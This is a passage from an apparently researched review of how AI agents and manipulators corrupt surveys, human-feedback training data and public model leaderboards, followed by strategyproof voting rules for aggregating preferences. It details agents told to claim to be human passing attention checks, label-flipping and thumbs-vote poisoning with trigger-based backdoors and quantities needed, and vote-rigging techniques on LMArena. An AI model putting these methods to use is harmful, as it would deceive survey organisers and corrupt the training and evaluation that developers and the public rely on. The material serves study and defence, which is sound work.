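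A short instruction was enough to bias the AI respondent's answers. Without the instruction, it named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time. When told never to answer negatively about China, it did so only 11.7% of the time. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

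Small models can also pass these checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three open models with seven or eight billion parameters through their own test survey. The 600 runs took about three hours on one computer, and the agents passed all the attention checks embedded in the survey's question pages. The web page's code helped them by labelling each field and listing the permitted answers.

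In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of checks on nine agents. Each agent was told to claim to be human and completed the same survey 40 times in January and February 2026. The table shows how often four of the checks caught each agent. Google's reCAPTCHA scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks. The hidden checkbox and hidden instruction are invisible to people but appear in the page's code. The paste log records attempts to paste text.

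| Agent | Running cost per survey | reCAPTCHA | Hidden checkbox | Paste log | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | electricity only | 8% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 | electricity only | 30% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | electricity only | 10% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.04 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $0.60 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
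| Browser Use | $0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity Comet | $0.50 | 0% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT Agent | $0.50 | 60% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | $1.81 | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

No single check caught every agent, but reCAPTCHA, the paste log and the hidden instruction together would have caught all 360 runs. That result probably won't last, because nobody had adapted these agents to avoid the checks. A manipulator who knows about the paste log can tell her agent to type instead. Honest people also paste text sometimes, so an organiser who rejects everyone who pastes will lose some honest participants.

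Survey participants earned £0.75 each, more than it cost to run any agent except Manus. A manipulator on a paid panel could therefore profit while distorting the results, once she had covered the cost of the hardware and accounts.

Written answers may help identify agents. Rilla and colleagues found that the agents differed from 3,242 human respondents much more in what they wrote than in their timing or ratings. However, they compared group averages, and an organiser has to judge individual respondents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a complete person. Combining several behavioural clues worked better, though a manipulator could remove individual clues with targeted instructions.

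Video was harder for agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of respondents from the survey company Prolific passed a video attention check, while agents passed in only 17% of 240 runs. This gap may close too, because Westwood's agent already had software to transcribe a video's sound and describe a still image from every three seconds. Celebi, Exley and colleagues, who compared online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory in *Mission Possible* (2026), recommend recruiting widely for a first study and then inviting only the people who gave good answers to take part in the main one.

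CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, are also becoming less effective. *HLL* (2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 on ten types of puzzle. On pages with distracting content, GPT-5.4 solved five types every time but averaged 22% on one that required selecting icons in order. Newer models may already do better.

### How many survey-takers are AI agents?

An agent that can complete a survey still needs an account on the panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing one survey is much easier than avoiding detection on a panel that tracks its members' devices, histories and behaviour across many surveys. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

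Estimates differ on how many agents are already on panels. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and found that agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The suspicious answers looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Careless or dishonest people were a much larger problem.

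*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, so errors like theirs can't explain most of the online failures. But people at home may be less careful than people with a researcher watching, and some may ask a chatbot for help, so the failure rate is an uncertain measure of how many participants were agents.

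Gordon's detector identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. But Prolific created the detector and funded the study. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to the tool. Even if the low figure is correct, it comes from ordinary surveys, where the usual motive is a small payment. A vote that could change a popular chatbot's behaviour would attract people with more to gain.

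Panel companies now check identities more strictly. CloudResearch says its Connect panel requires a government identity document and a matching selfie, but acknowledges that an agent could use a stolen identity or a compromised account. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive Bradley says his company also verifies identity documents and has monitored every question for non-human behaviour since February 2026.

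### Credentials that prove only personhood

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), with two basic requirements: the issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link a holder's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

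These requirements seem to conflict, because catching a second vote means recognising the voter. One common design resolves this with cryptography:

1. The issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before.
2. Her phone generates a secret number, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a list of members.
3. When she votes, the phone combines the secret number with the name of the consultation to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a proof that the pseudonym comes from someone on the list, without revealing whom.
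4. The organiser rejects any pseudonym that has already voted.

The pseudonym is H(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the secret number, *c* is the name of the consultation, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A second vote in the same consultation produces the same pseudonym, so the organiser detects it, while a vote in another consultation produces an unrelated pseudonym.

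The first step requires something a person can do only once, which cryptography can't provide. Researchers have tried memory tests designed to confuse anyone who takes them a second time, but Conitzer and Yokoo report that the results were far too unreliable for practical use. World, a company that issues digital identities, scans people's irises and compares each scan with earlier enrolments. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews decentralised schemes that instead rely on members vouching for one another or appearing in a particular place at a set time.

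A credential doesn't show who is using it, so its owner can sell it or rent it out for one vote. Siddarth and colleagues explain that many schemes pay members a regular income so that keeping an identity is worth more than selling it. In September 2020, the Idena network paid the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month. This income discourages selling but not renting. A member wouldn't give up $50 a month for a single payment of $20, but she could vote as instructed for $5 and keep both the credential and the income.

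Simpler checks cost even less to evade. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the market for fake accounts, verifying one by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. At the US price, with an agent costing $0.04 per survey, a thousand fake votes would cost about $300 if the organiser required only a phone number. A cost-based voting rule won't work at that price when a firm has thousands of dollars at stake.

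### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) describes proof of humanity as a balance between privacy, free speech and authenticity. People may hesitate to criticise a government if they need its credential to speak. The main response to this problem is to use unlinkable pseudonyms, which prevent the issuer from seeing where anyone uses a credential. But the issuer still has to collect documents or body scans at enrolment, and a stolen iris scan is harder to replace than a password. Paying people to enrol also raises doubts about their consent, which is why Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying people for iris scans in January 2025.

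Any check also excludes some of the people whose views the organiser wants. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that official identity documents are a problem for 1.1 billion people. Accepting credentials from several issuers would let more of them in, but someone who qualifies with five issuers could then vote five times. The organiser can limit this by accepting only a few issuers, but this excludes more people.

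The issuer can refuse to enrol its opponents, or invent members and vote on their behalf. The cryptography that protects real voters would also hide the invented ones, because nobody could trace their votes to the enrolment records. Independent audits of enrolment and splitting control between several organisations would help. Decentralised schemes try to avoid a central issuer, but in those that rely on vouching, colluding members can admit fake ones, a problem Douceur described.

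### Real people who vote together

Coalition members pass any identity check because each is a different real person with her own documents or credential. The organiser can't tell a paid voter from one who sincerely holds the same opinion unless he learns of the payment.

A persona swarm can also influence the result without voting. The Max Planck Society's summary warns of "synthetic consensus", the false impression that everyone agrees. If a swarm convinces real people that most users want a chatbot to give political opinions, some may change their minds and vote accordingly. Checking identities won't prevent this, because these voters are real and are expressing views they now hold.

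Random invitations limit a coalition because its members can't choose to take part. Suppose 5,000 campaigners want to change a chatbot's rules in a country with 250 million adults. If anyone can vote, all 5,000 can take part and could easily outnumber everyone else. If the organiser instead invites 1,000 adults at random, there is about a 2% chance that any campaigner is among them. To influence the vote, the campaigners would then have to find the invited people and persuade or pay them, so the organiser needs to keep the invitation list secret until voting ends.

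## Attacks on crowdsourced comparisons and thumbs votes

An organiser who invites people at random controls who votes and what they vote on. A developer who collects votes through a chatbot's feedback buttons controls neither, because anyone with an account can vote on responses to prompts they wrote themselves. The developer has more control over paid labelers, but a few of them may supply much of the data. With both feedback buttons and paid labelers, the damage one manipulator can do depends on how many honest votes cover the same subject.

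### How much influence an extra vote buys

Suppose 100 honest people compare answers *a* and *b*, and 70 of them prefer *a*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), about 0.85. If a manipulator opens extra accounts and adds *s* votes for *b*, the gap becomes

r_a − r_b = ln(70 / (30 + s))

Forty fake votes tie the scores, and one more puts *b* ahead. The attacker needs one vote more than the honest majority's lead. Here that is 41 votes, or 29% of all the votes on this pair.

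A manipulator can have a large effect without reversing the order. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF. Training multiplies the odds that the model writes *a* rather than *b* by

exp((r_a − r_b) / β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the value in their experiments, the honest votes multiply the odds by about 4,800. Twenty fake votes leave *a* ahead by 70 to 50, but the multiplier falls to 29. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

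Fake votes have much more effect on a rare prompt, where few people have voted. If five honest people have voted and four prefer *a*, four fake votes put *b* ahead by five to four. The first fake vote lowers the log-odds gap by 0.69, about twenty times as much as it would if 100 people had voted. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, those four votes are 0.004% of the total but 44% of the votes on that prompt.

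The same applies to topics. If 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are about tax law and split 700 to 300, a manipulator must add 401 votes, equal to 0.4% of the dataset, to reverse the majority. Reversing a 70-to-30 split across the whole dataset would take 40,001. This calculation treats topics as separate, but in a real reward model, votes on one topic also affect scores on related ones.

A dishonest labeler needs fewer votes than someone who can only add them, because misreporting her preference on a pair the developer assigned her takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the example with 100 votes, 21 such flips are enough, compared with 41 added votes. Most laboratory experiments count flipped labels, so a manipulator who adds votes through extra accounts might need about twice the number of flips in those experiments to get the same effect.

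### One user with a thumbs button

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could teach a model something false. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the replies but can't edit them, so she has to get the model to produce the falsehood some of the time and reward it when it does. The researchers simulated her conversations, mixed them with ordinary preference data, and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the mixture. Most tests used KTO, a training method that learns from thumbs votes on individual replies instead of comparisons.

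In one test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples and promoted claims about a fictional animal called a wag. Training raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement over the true one from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the problem.

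Another test used false financial headlines, which the untouched model already chose 34% of the time. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate rose to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. This is probably because the attacker cast nearly all the votes on her subject, and thousands of votes on other subjects did little to offset hers.

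The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. When simply asked what a wag was, it generally gave the same answer as before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of its answers. The exception was computer code, where, after 200 malicious examples, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model already tends to do than add a claim that contradicts what the model has learned.

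They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They describe the effect as comparable, but they report much lower rates, 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in open answers. The experiments therefore give better evidence that one user can reinforce a model's existing bad habit than that one user can plant a new belief. The experiments also use at least one malicious example per hundred ordinary ones, while a popular chatbot may collect millions of votes.

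### Experiments with dishonest labelers

In most other experiments, the attacker changes preferences that labelers have already recorded. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels to make a model's answers longer, which would raise the bill for customers who pay by length. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to move one chosen answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned data could make 21 models mention a company or politician more often. Kusaka and colleagues looked for the fewest label flips that would produce a given effect.

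| Study | What the attacker controls | Model | Share of data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | LLaMA-7B | 5% | 73% of answers longer than the clean model's |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | LLaMA-7B reward model | 0.3% | Chosen answer promoted with 100% success |
| Fu and colleagues | Text of preferred answers, plus a trigger phrase in prompts | Llama-2-7B | 3% | Target named 67 percentage points more often when the phrase appears |
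| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | Llama-2-13B | 4% | Answers 127% longer on average |
| Hillel and colleagues | Own prompts and votes | Zephyr-7B | 10% | False claim chosen 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5% |

The 0.3% figure amounts to roughly 90 flipped labels in a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons. Wu and colleagues explain that the dataset covers a limited set of prompts and contains many nearly identical answers. An attacker who flips the labels on answers resembling her target can therefore control much of the relevant evidence with few flips. When the researchers then trained a language model with RLHF, flipping 1% of the labels made it choose the target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%. They ran the language-model experiments only once because of the cost. In a separate test on product recommendations, the attack needed 5% of the data to succeed every time.

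Making all of a model's answers longer is a broader goal and takes more labels. Kusaka and colleagues began with an attack that flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, or about 8,000. They then reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. Their method starts from a reward model that describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. The fitted weights depend on the labels only through the total

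Σ pᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair *i*, and pᵢ is the share of labels favouring the first answer. Many sets of flips give the same total, so an attacker can look for the smallest. This works best when there are many more comparisons than features. The method saved 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and nothing on one of 3,820. The smaller attack was also weaker in practice. On Llama-2-13B, the full set of flips lengthened answers by 163% on average, compared with 127% for the reduced set.

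Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived the minimum number of comparisons an attacker must flip to steer DPO to her target in a simplified class of models. Training settles where the pulls of all the comparisons on the model cancel out. At the attacker's target, the honest data would pull the model away with some total strength G, which her flips must cancel. Each flip changes the total pull by at most 2β, so she needs at least G/(2β) flips. G tends to be larger when more honest comparisons conflict with her aim. In a small test with 50 real comparisons, seven flips brought the model close to the attacker's target.

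Yang and colleagues also summarise a result from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which studies attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping labels. The number of comparisons they need grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This result applies to forcing a model to adopt a complete pattern of behaviour. It doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that 100 malicious examples still worked among 10,000 ordinary ones, because Hillel's attacker wanted only one claim on a subject that almost nobody else had voted on.

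An attack's effect also depends on the model and training method. In *PoisonBench*, the attack that raised mentions by 67 percentage points in Llama-2-7B raised them by 12 in Llama-2-13B. It had almost no effect on Yi-1.5-9B but added 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B, so a model's size doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability. The attacker in these tests could rewrite answers, which a voter can't do. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, studied backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They needed to poison only 0.5% of the data with DPO, compared with at least 4% for methods based on reinforcement learning.

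Careful attackers can avoid the side effects that would expose them. Wang and colleagues made a model's answers longer by flipping 5% of labels at random among pairs in which labelers had preferred the shorter answer, but the share of harmful answers also rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. When they chose the flips to avoid weakening the model's safety training, answers became even longer and the harmful share reached only 9.9%. *SAFER* (2025) reports an attack on safety itself, which lowered a reward model's safety scores while largely preserving its judgment of ordinary chat. A cruder method damaged both, so a developer who tested only chat quality would have noticed it but could have missed the careful attack.

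### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and gives each model one overall score. Developers fit scores in much the same way when they train a reward model. A high rank is good publicity, so a company has a reason to rig the vote.

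A manipulator first has to work out which model wrote which answer. The simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) assume she can. In them, raising a model from 129th place by one place took 126 votes, by five places 415, and by fifty places 1,246. These figures count only votes on pairs that include her model. With more than a hundred models on the site, she would see it in about 1% of pairs, so gaining even one place could require more than 10,000 visits.

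*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. The scores are all connected, because each model's score depends on the strength of its opponents. A manipulator who wants model X to overtake model Y can therefore vote against Y when the site pairs it with a third model, which lowers Y's score although X isn't involved. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank. In one demonstration, a model gained 15 places with rigging but only one from about 27,000 normal votes.

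The site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name. Min and colleagues reported the weakness to the site's operators in September 2024 and ran their tests on a copy of the data, so their results don't show how many rigged votes the live site would have caught. *InterPol* (2026) describes a better detector for identifying the anonymous models and finds that greater accuracy directly reduces the number of visits a manipulator needs.

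Larger leaderboards are harder to rig, but the order of closely matched models remains fragile. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds manipulation feasible on boards with about 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search, and predicts that the main text board, with over five million, would require more rigged votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many forged votes a claim about two models can withstand. With 1.8 million real votes, the order of clearly separated models is safe against about 2,000 forgeries. When the guarantee had to cover every pair of models at once, the method couldn't certify that one version of GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing two votes from the data behind an earlier Chatbot Arena ranking would have swapped first and second place.

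Leaderboard votes can also become training data, since the Arena has published many of its conversations and votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment that trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of Arena data. Models trained on more of it did better on a test made from Arena prompts, but the gains didn't carry over to general ability. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has a reason to train on Arena data, and would also be training on any rigged votes it contains. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has trained a model on rigged votes.

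### Organised users

Real users can also coordinate what they type and how they vote, without creating fake accounts. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) defines it as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model's behaviour. The users may be fans promoting a musician or workers resisting a platform's rules.

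Vote counting gives a rough idea of how large such a coalition has to be. Suppose a share α of all users agree to put a certain phrase in their prompts and always vote for the same kind of answer. Among everyone else, a share ξ of prompts contain the phrase. If each user votes equally often, the coalition casts most of the votes on prompts with that phrase when

α > (1 − α)ξ

If one in a thousand ordinary prompts contains the phrase a coalition is targeting, about 1,000 people in a million can capture it. If one in ten does, the coalition needs about 91,000. These figures assume the worst case for the coalition, in which everyone else votes against it. The easiest phrases to capture are also the least useful, because few people outside the coalition type them. A campaign to change how a chatbot discusses tax law has to compete with the votes of everyone who asks about tax.

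Coordination can fail even when a group is large enough. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that when members follow the plan imperfectly, errors in the labels they supply do the most harm to the group's effort. An organiser may therefore do better with a small, disciplined group than with a larger one that makes more mistakes. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that two groups could hinder each other even when their aims seemed far apart, and that a large group could cancel the effect of another. Small changes had a much greater effect on a language model than on a simpler linear one. Battiloro and colleagues give formulas that let each group estimate its success with only partial knowledge of the others. Their results are for classifiers, which sort items into categories, so they are only a guide to what would happen in RLHF.

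### What is known about real attacks

OpenAI confirmed in its account of its April 2025 update that it had trained a released model on thumbs votes. Hillel and colleagues write that providers periodically update their models with user feedback, but that commercial systems may have private safeguards that outsiders can't test. They told major providers about their attack before publishing it. To estimate the risk to a particular chatbot, an outsider would need to know how many votes its developer uses on each subject, how much weight it gives them, and which ones it removes.

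Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, though it predates RLHF chatbots and didn't involve votes. Microsoft shut Tay down in 2016 after 16 hours because it had begun posting offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) attributes this to Tay's interactions with trolls. They were ordinary users of a public service and may not have needed fake accounts.

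The experiments on preference data used simulated attackers, and none documents a real Sybil campaign against a commercial chatbot's training feedback. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such campaign has happened, because successful fake votes would look like sincere ones and usually only the developer can examine the logs.

### Would filters stop these attacks?

The most alarming figures may overstate the risk, because most laboratory attacks go straight into the training data, whereas developers can remove duplicates, limit the number of votes per account and check labelers' work. The attack that succeeded with 0.3% of the labels relied on many nearly identical comparisons, so merging them would weaken it. A single account that cast 200 votes on an imaginary animal would also be easy to notice.

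But an attacker can adapt to simple limits. If a developer counted only ten votes per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast 200 votes, and verifying them by text message would cost about $5 at the average US price. Removing exact copies wouldn't be enough either. When Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of their malicious prompts, the attack worked just as well on two-option questions and slightly better in open answers.

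Checking labelers against one another catches people who click at random but is less likely to catch someone who answers honestly except on one topic. If that topic makes up 1% of her work, her agreement rate with other labelers can fall by at most one percentage point. Wu and colleagues add that even a person reading the data can't reliably identify malicious votes, since an unusual preference may be sincere.

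They also tested three automatic defences against the language-model attack. One looked for statistical outliers, another removed the comparisons that the model fitted worst, and the third added random noise to the labels and corrected for it during training. None had a significant effect. The third did better on product recommendations, where it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting an item and about 40% for demoting one. Researchers had designed these methods for other kinds of data, so their failure doesn't rule out a better filter.

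*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had flipped their labels, without trying to recognise malicious votes. If the developer expects at most *K* flipped labels, the method removes *K* comparisons. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Either way, the developer loses honest information. Removal helps most when the attacker has concentrated on influential comparisons, and some flips may remain among the rest.

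For paid labeling, Wu and colleagues recommend using many labelers, giving each a small part of the work, and taking a majority vote on every pair. The dataset in their main example came from a project in which 70 people produced about 330,000 comparisons, so four dishonest labelers could have corrupted nearly 6% of them. If three different labelers, chosen at random, judged each pair and the honest ones always agreed, the four would hold a majority on about 0.7% of pairs. With five labelers per pair, that would fall below 0.1%. The developer would pay three or five times as much for each comparison, and the protection would fail if one person controlled a large share of the labeling accounts.

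Majority votes are harder to get for thumbs feedback because a user usually votes on a reply to her own prompt, which nobody else has seen. To get a second opinion, the developer would have to show the conversation to other people, which costs money and may expose private information.

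## Learning rules that limit what a manipulator gains

Filters try to remove dishonest votes before training. A developer can instead keep every vote and combine them with a rule that gives a dishonest labeler little to gain. Most of the rules proposed so far address misreporting by a labeler with one account, so they do not necessarily limit what a manipulator can gain from fake accounts or a coalition.

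### How one labeler can outweigh ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues examine a method that fits a separate reward model for each labeler and trains the language model to earn the highest total reward across those models. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and assume that a labeler's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features and that labelers differ only in their weights.

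Suppose the features are accuracy, humour and headings. Ten labelers give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else, and an eleventh cares only about humour. The model can write answer *a*, with 10 points of accuracy, or answer *b*, with 0.1 points of humour and 10 of headings. If everyone is honest, *a* is worth 100 in total and *b* is worth 0.1, so the model learns to write *a*. If the eleventh labeler instead pretends to give headings a weight of 11, *b* appears to be worth 110 and the model learns to write it. The real total falls from 100 to 0.1, all of which goes to her.

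The manipulator never has to state a weight. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, consistent choices imply a large gap in scores, so she only needs to pick the answer with more headings nearly every time, even when the difference is small. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's votes and would give her much less power, but it also reflects less of how strongly people feel. A cap on the weights doesn't solve the problem if most honest preferences are mild. In the proof, all the honest labelers together barely match one labeler who reports the maximum.

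### Why strategyproof training can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible total value, which is 1% for 100 labelers.

The proof turns any election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each voter becomes a labeler who values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that any strategyproof, non-random voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

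Suppose one of ten labelers is the dictator. She ranks *a* first and *b* second, while the other nine rank *b* first and *a* last. The rule picks *a*, which is worth 1 in total, although *b* is worth almost 10. A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers avoids dictatorship, but its choice is worth almost nothing when everybody dislikes both.

Randomness doesn't help, because a strategyproof randomized rule can only be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed answers. Suppose ten labelers each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and every other answer at about 0. A randomly chosen dictator picks an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth almost 10. A two-answer rule is unlikely to include that second choice when there are many possible answers.

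This limit describes the worst case and assumes that labelers may have any preferences. It does not apply to the median of ratings on a scale, because everyone's preferences there have a single peak. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar exception in RLHF.

### Taking the median of labelers' weights

Their algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has five steps:

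1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that would also fit her comparisons reasonably well. The range narrows as she makes more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Since each labeler's true weights could lie anywhere in her range, this produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score every version of the model that training could produce, using whichever medians in the set are least favourable to it.
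5. Choose the version with the highest score.

The algorithm assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This is a strong assumption, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. When it holds, the best model maximizes a feature if its median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative. As with the median of ratings on a scale, a labeler who wants more headings can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, and pretending to dislike headings could only hurt her.

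If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the rule would be strategyproof. With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, and this leaves some room for gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler gains no more than

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

from misreporting. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Leaving κ unchanged, four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain.

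The average value per labeler falls short of the best possible by at most roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

if constants, logarithms and a factor for coverage are left out. The second term reflects estimation error. Because *k* multiplies it, a developer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep this term from growing. With 100 labelers and 10 features, it falls below 1 only when each labeler makes more than 100,000 comparisons. The algorithm may do better than this upper limit in practice, but the paper's results are theoretical.

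The first term is the value lost by using a median instead of an average. It shrinks with more labelers only if the median and the average of people's weights are close. Suppose 60% of people give headings a weight of −1 and 40% give them +3. The average is +0.6, so headings would raise the total value, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The rule resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, which reduces total value when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

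### Voting on each choice the model faces

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and ask how a developer should combine weights that people have already reported. They summarise a trained model by its impact vector, a list with one number for each feature:

ψ = average over pairs of [(features of answer 1 − features of answer 2) × (P − 1/2)]

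where P is the model's chance of choosing answer 1, and the average runs over the pairs of answers that the model will have to choose between in use. A person's benefit, compared with a model that chooses at random, is the sum of her weights multiplied by these numbers.

Suppose two kinds of pair are equally common. In one, answer 1 has two more headings and the model chooses it 75% of the time, which contributes 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5. In the other, answer 1 has one more joke and the model chooses it 10% of the time, which contributes 1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.4. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the contributions are 0.25 for headings and −0.2 for jokes. Someone who gives headings a weight of 3 and jokes a weight of 1 gains 3 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.55.

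The developer can now look for the best impact vector instead of working with the model's parameters. Each person's benefit is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so this is a standard linear optimisation problem. This formulation also leads to a family of strategyproof rules. The developer uses each person's reported weights to work out which answer that person prefers in each pair, and ignores the strength of the preference. A separate vote then settles each pair. The rule for counting votes can differ between pairs, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to choose it and a unanimous vote always decides the pair. A false vote then moves the model away from what the voter wants on that pair and changes nothing on the others.

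One member of this family is random dictatorship, in which the model answers each question as if it had drawn one person at random and followed her preference. The probability of each answer equals its share of the vote. In the ten-person vote on tax questions, the chatbot would set out both sides in 60% of its replies and give an opinion in 40%. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single trained model can give every person the same benefit as this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each participant.

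In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all the possible value. This happens when a few people feel very strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. To see how much it loses with real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated its effect on four sets of human choices:

| What people chose | Average majority margin | Share of possible value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
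| Which chatbot answer is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses were smaller where people agreed more. The chatbot data come from 2,387 people and the food data from only 19. These figures measure the losses the rule causes when everyone is honest, so they don't show how much manipulation it would prevent.

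Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF is close to random dictatorship. If the pairs used in training match those the model faces later, RLHF has the same effect as following a randomly drawn labeler on each pair. If labelers also choose with perfect consistency, ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. This result seems to contradict *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which cites a proof that labelers can gain by misreporting in RLHF.

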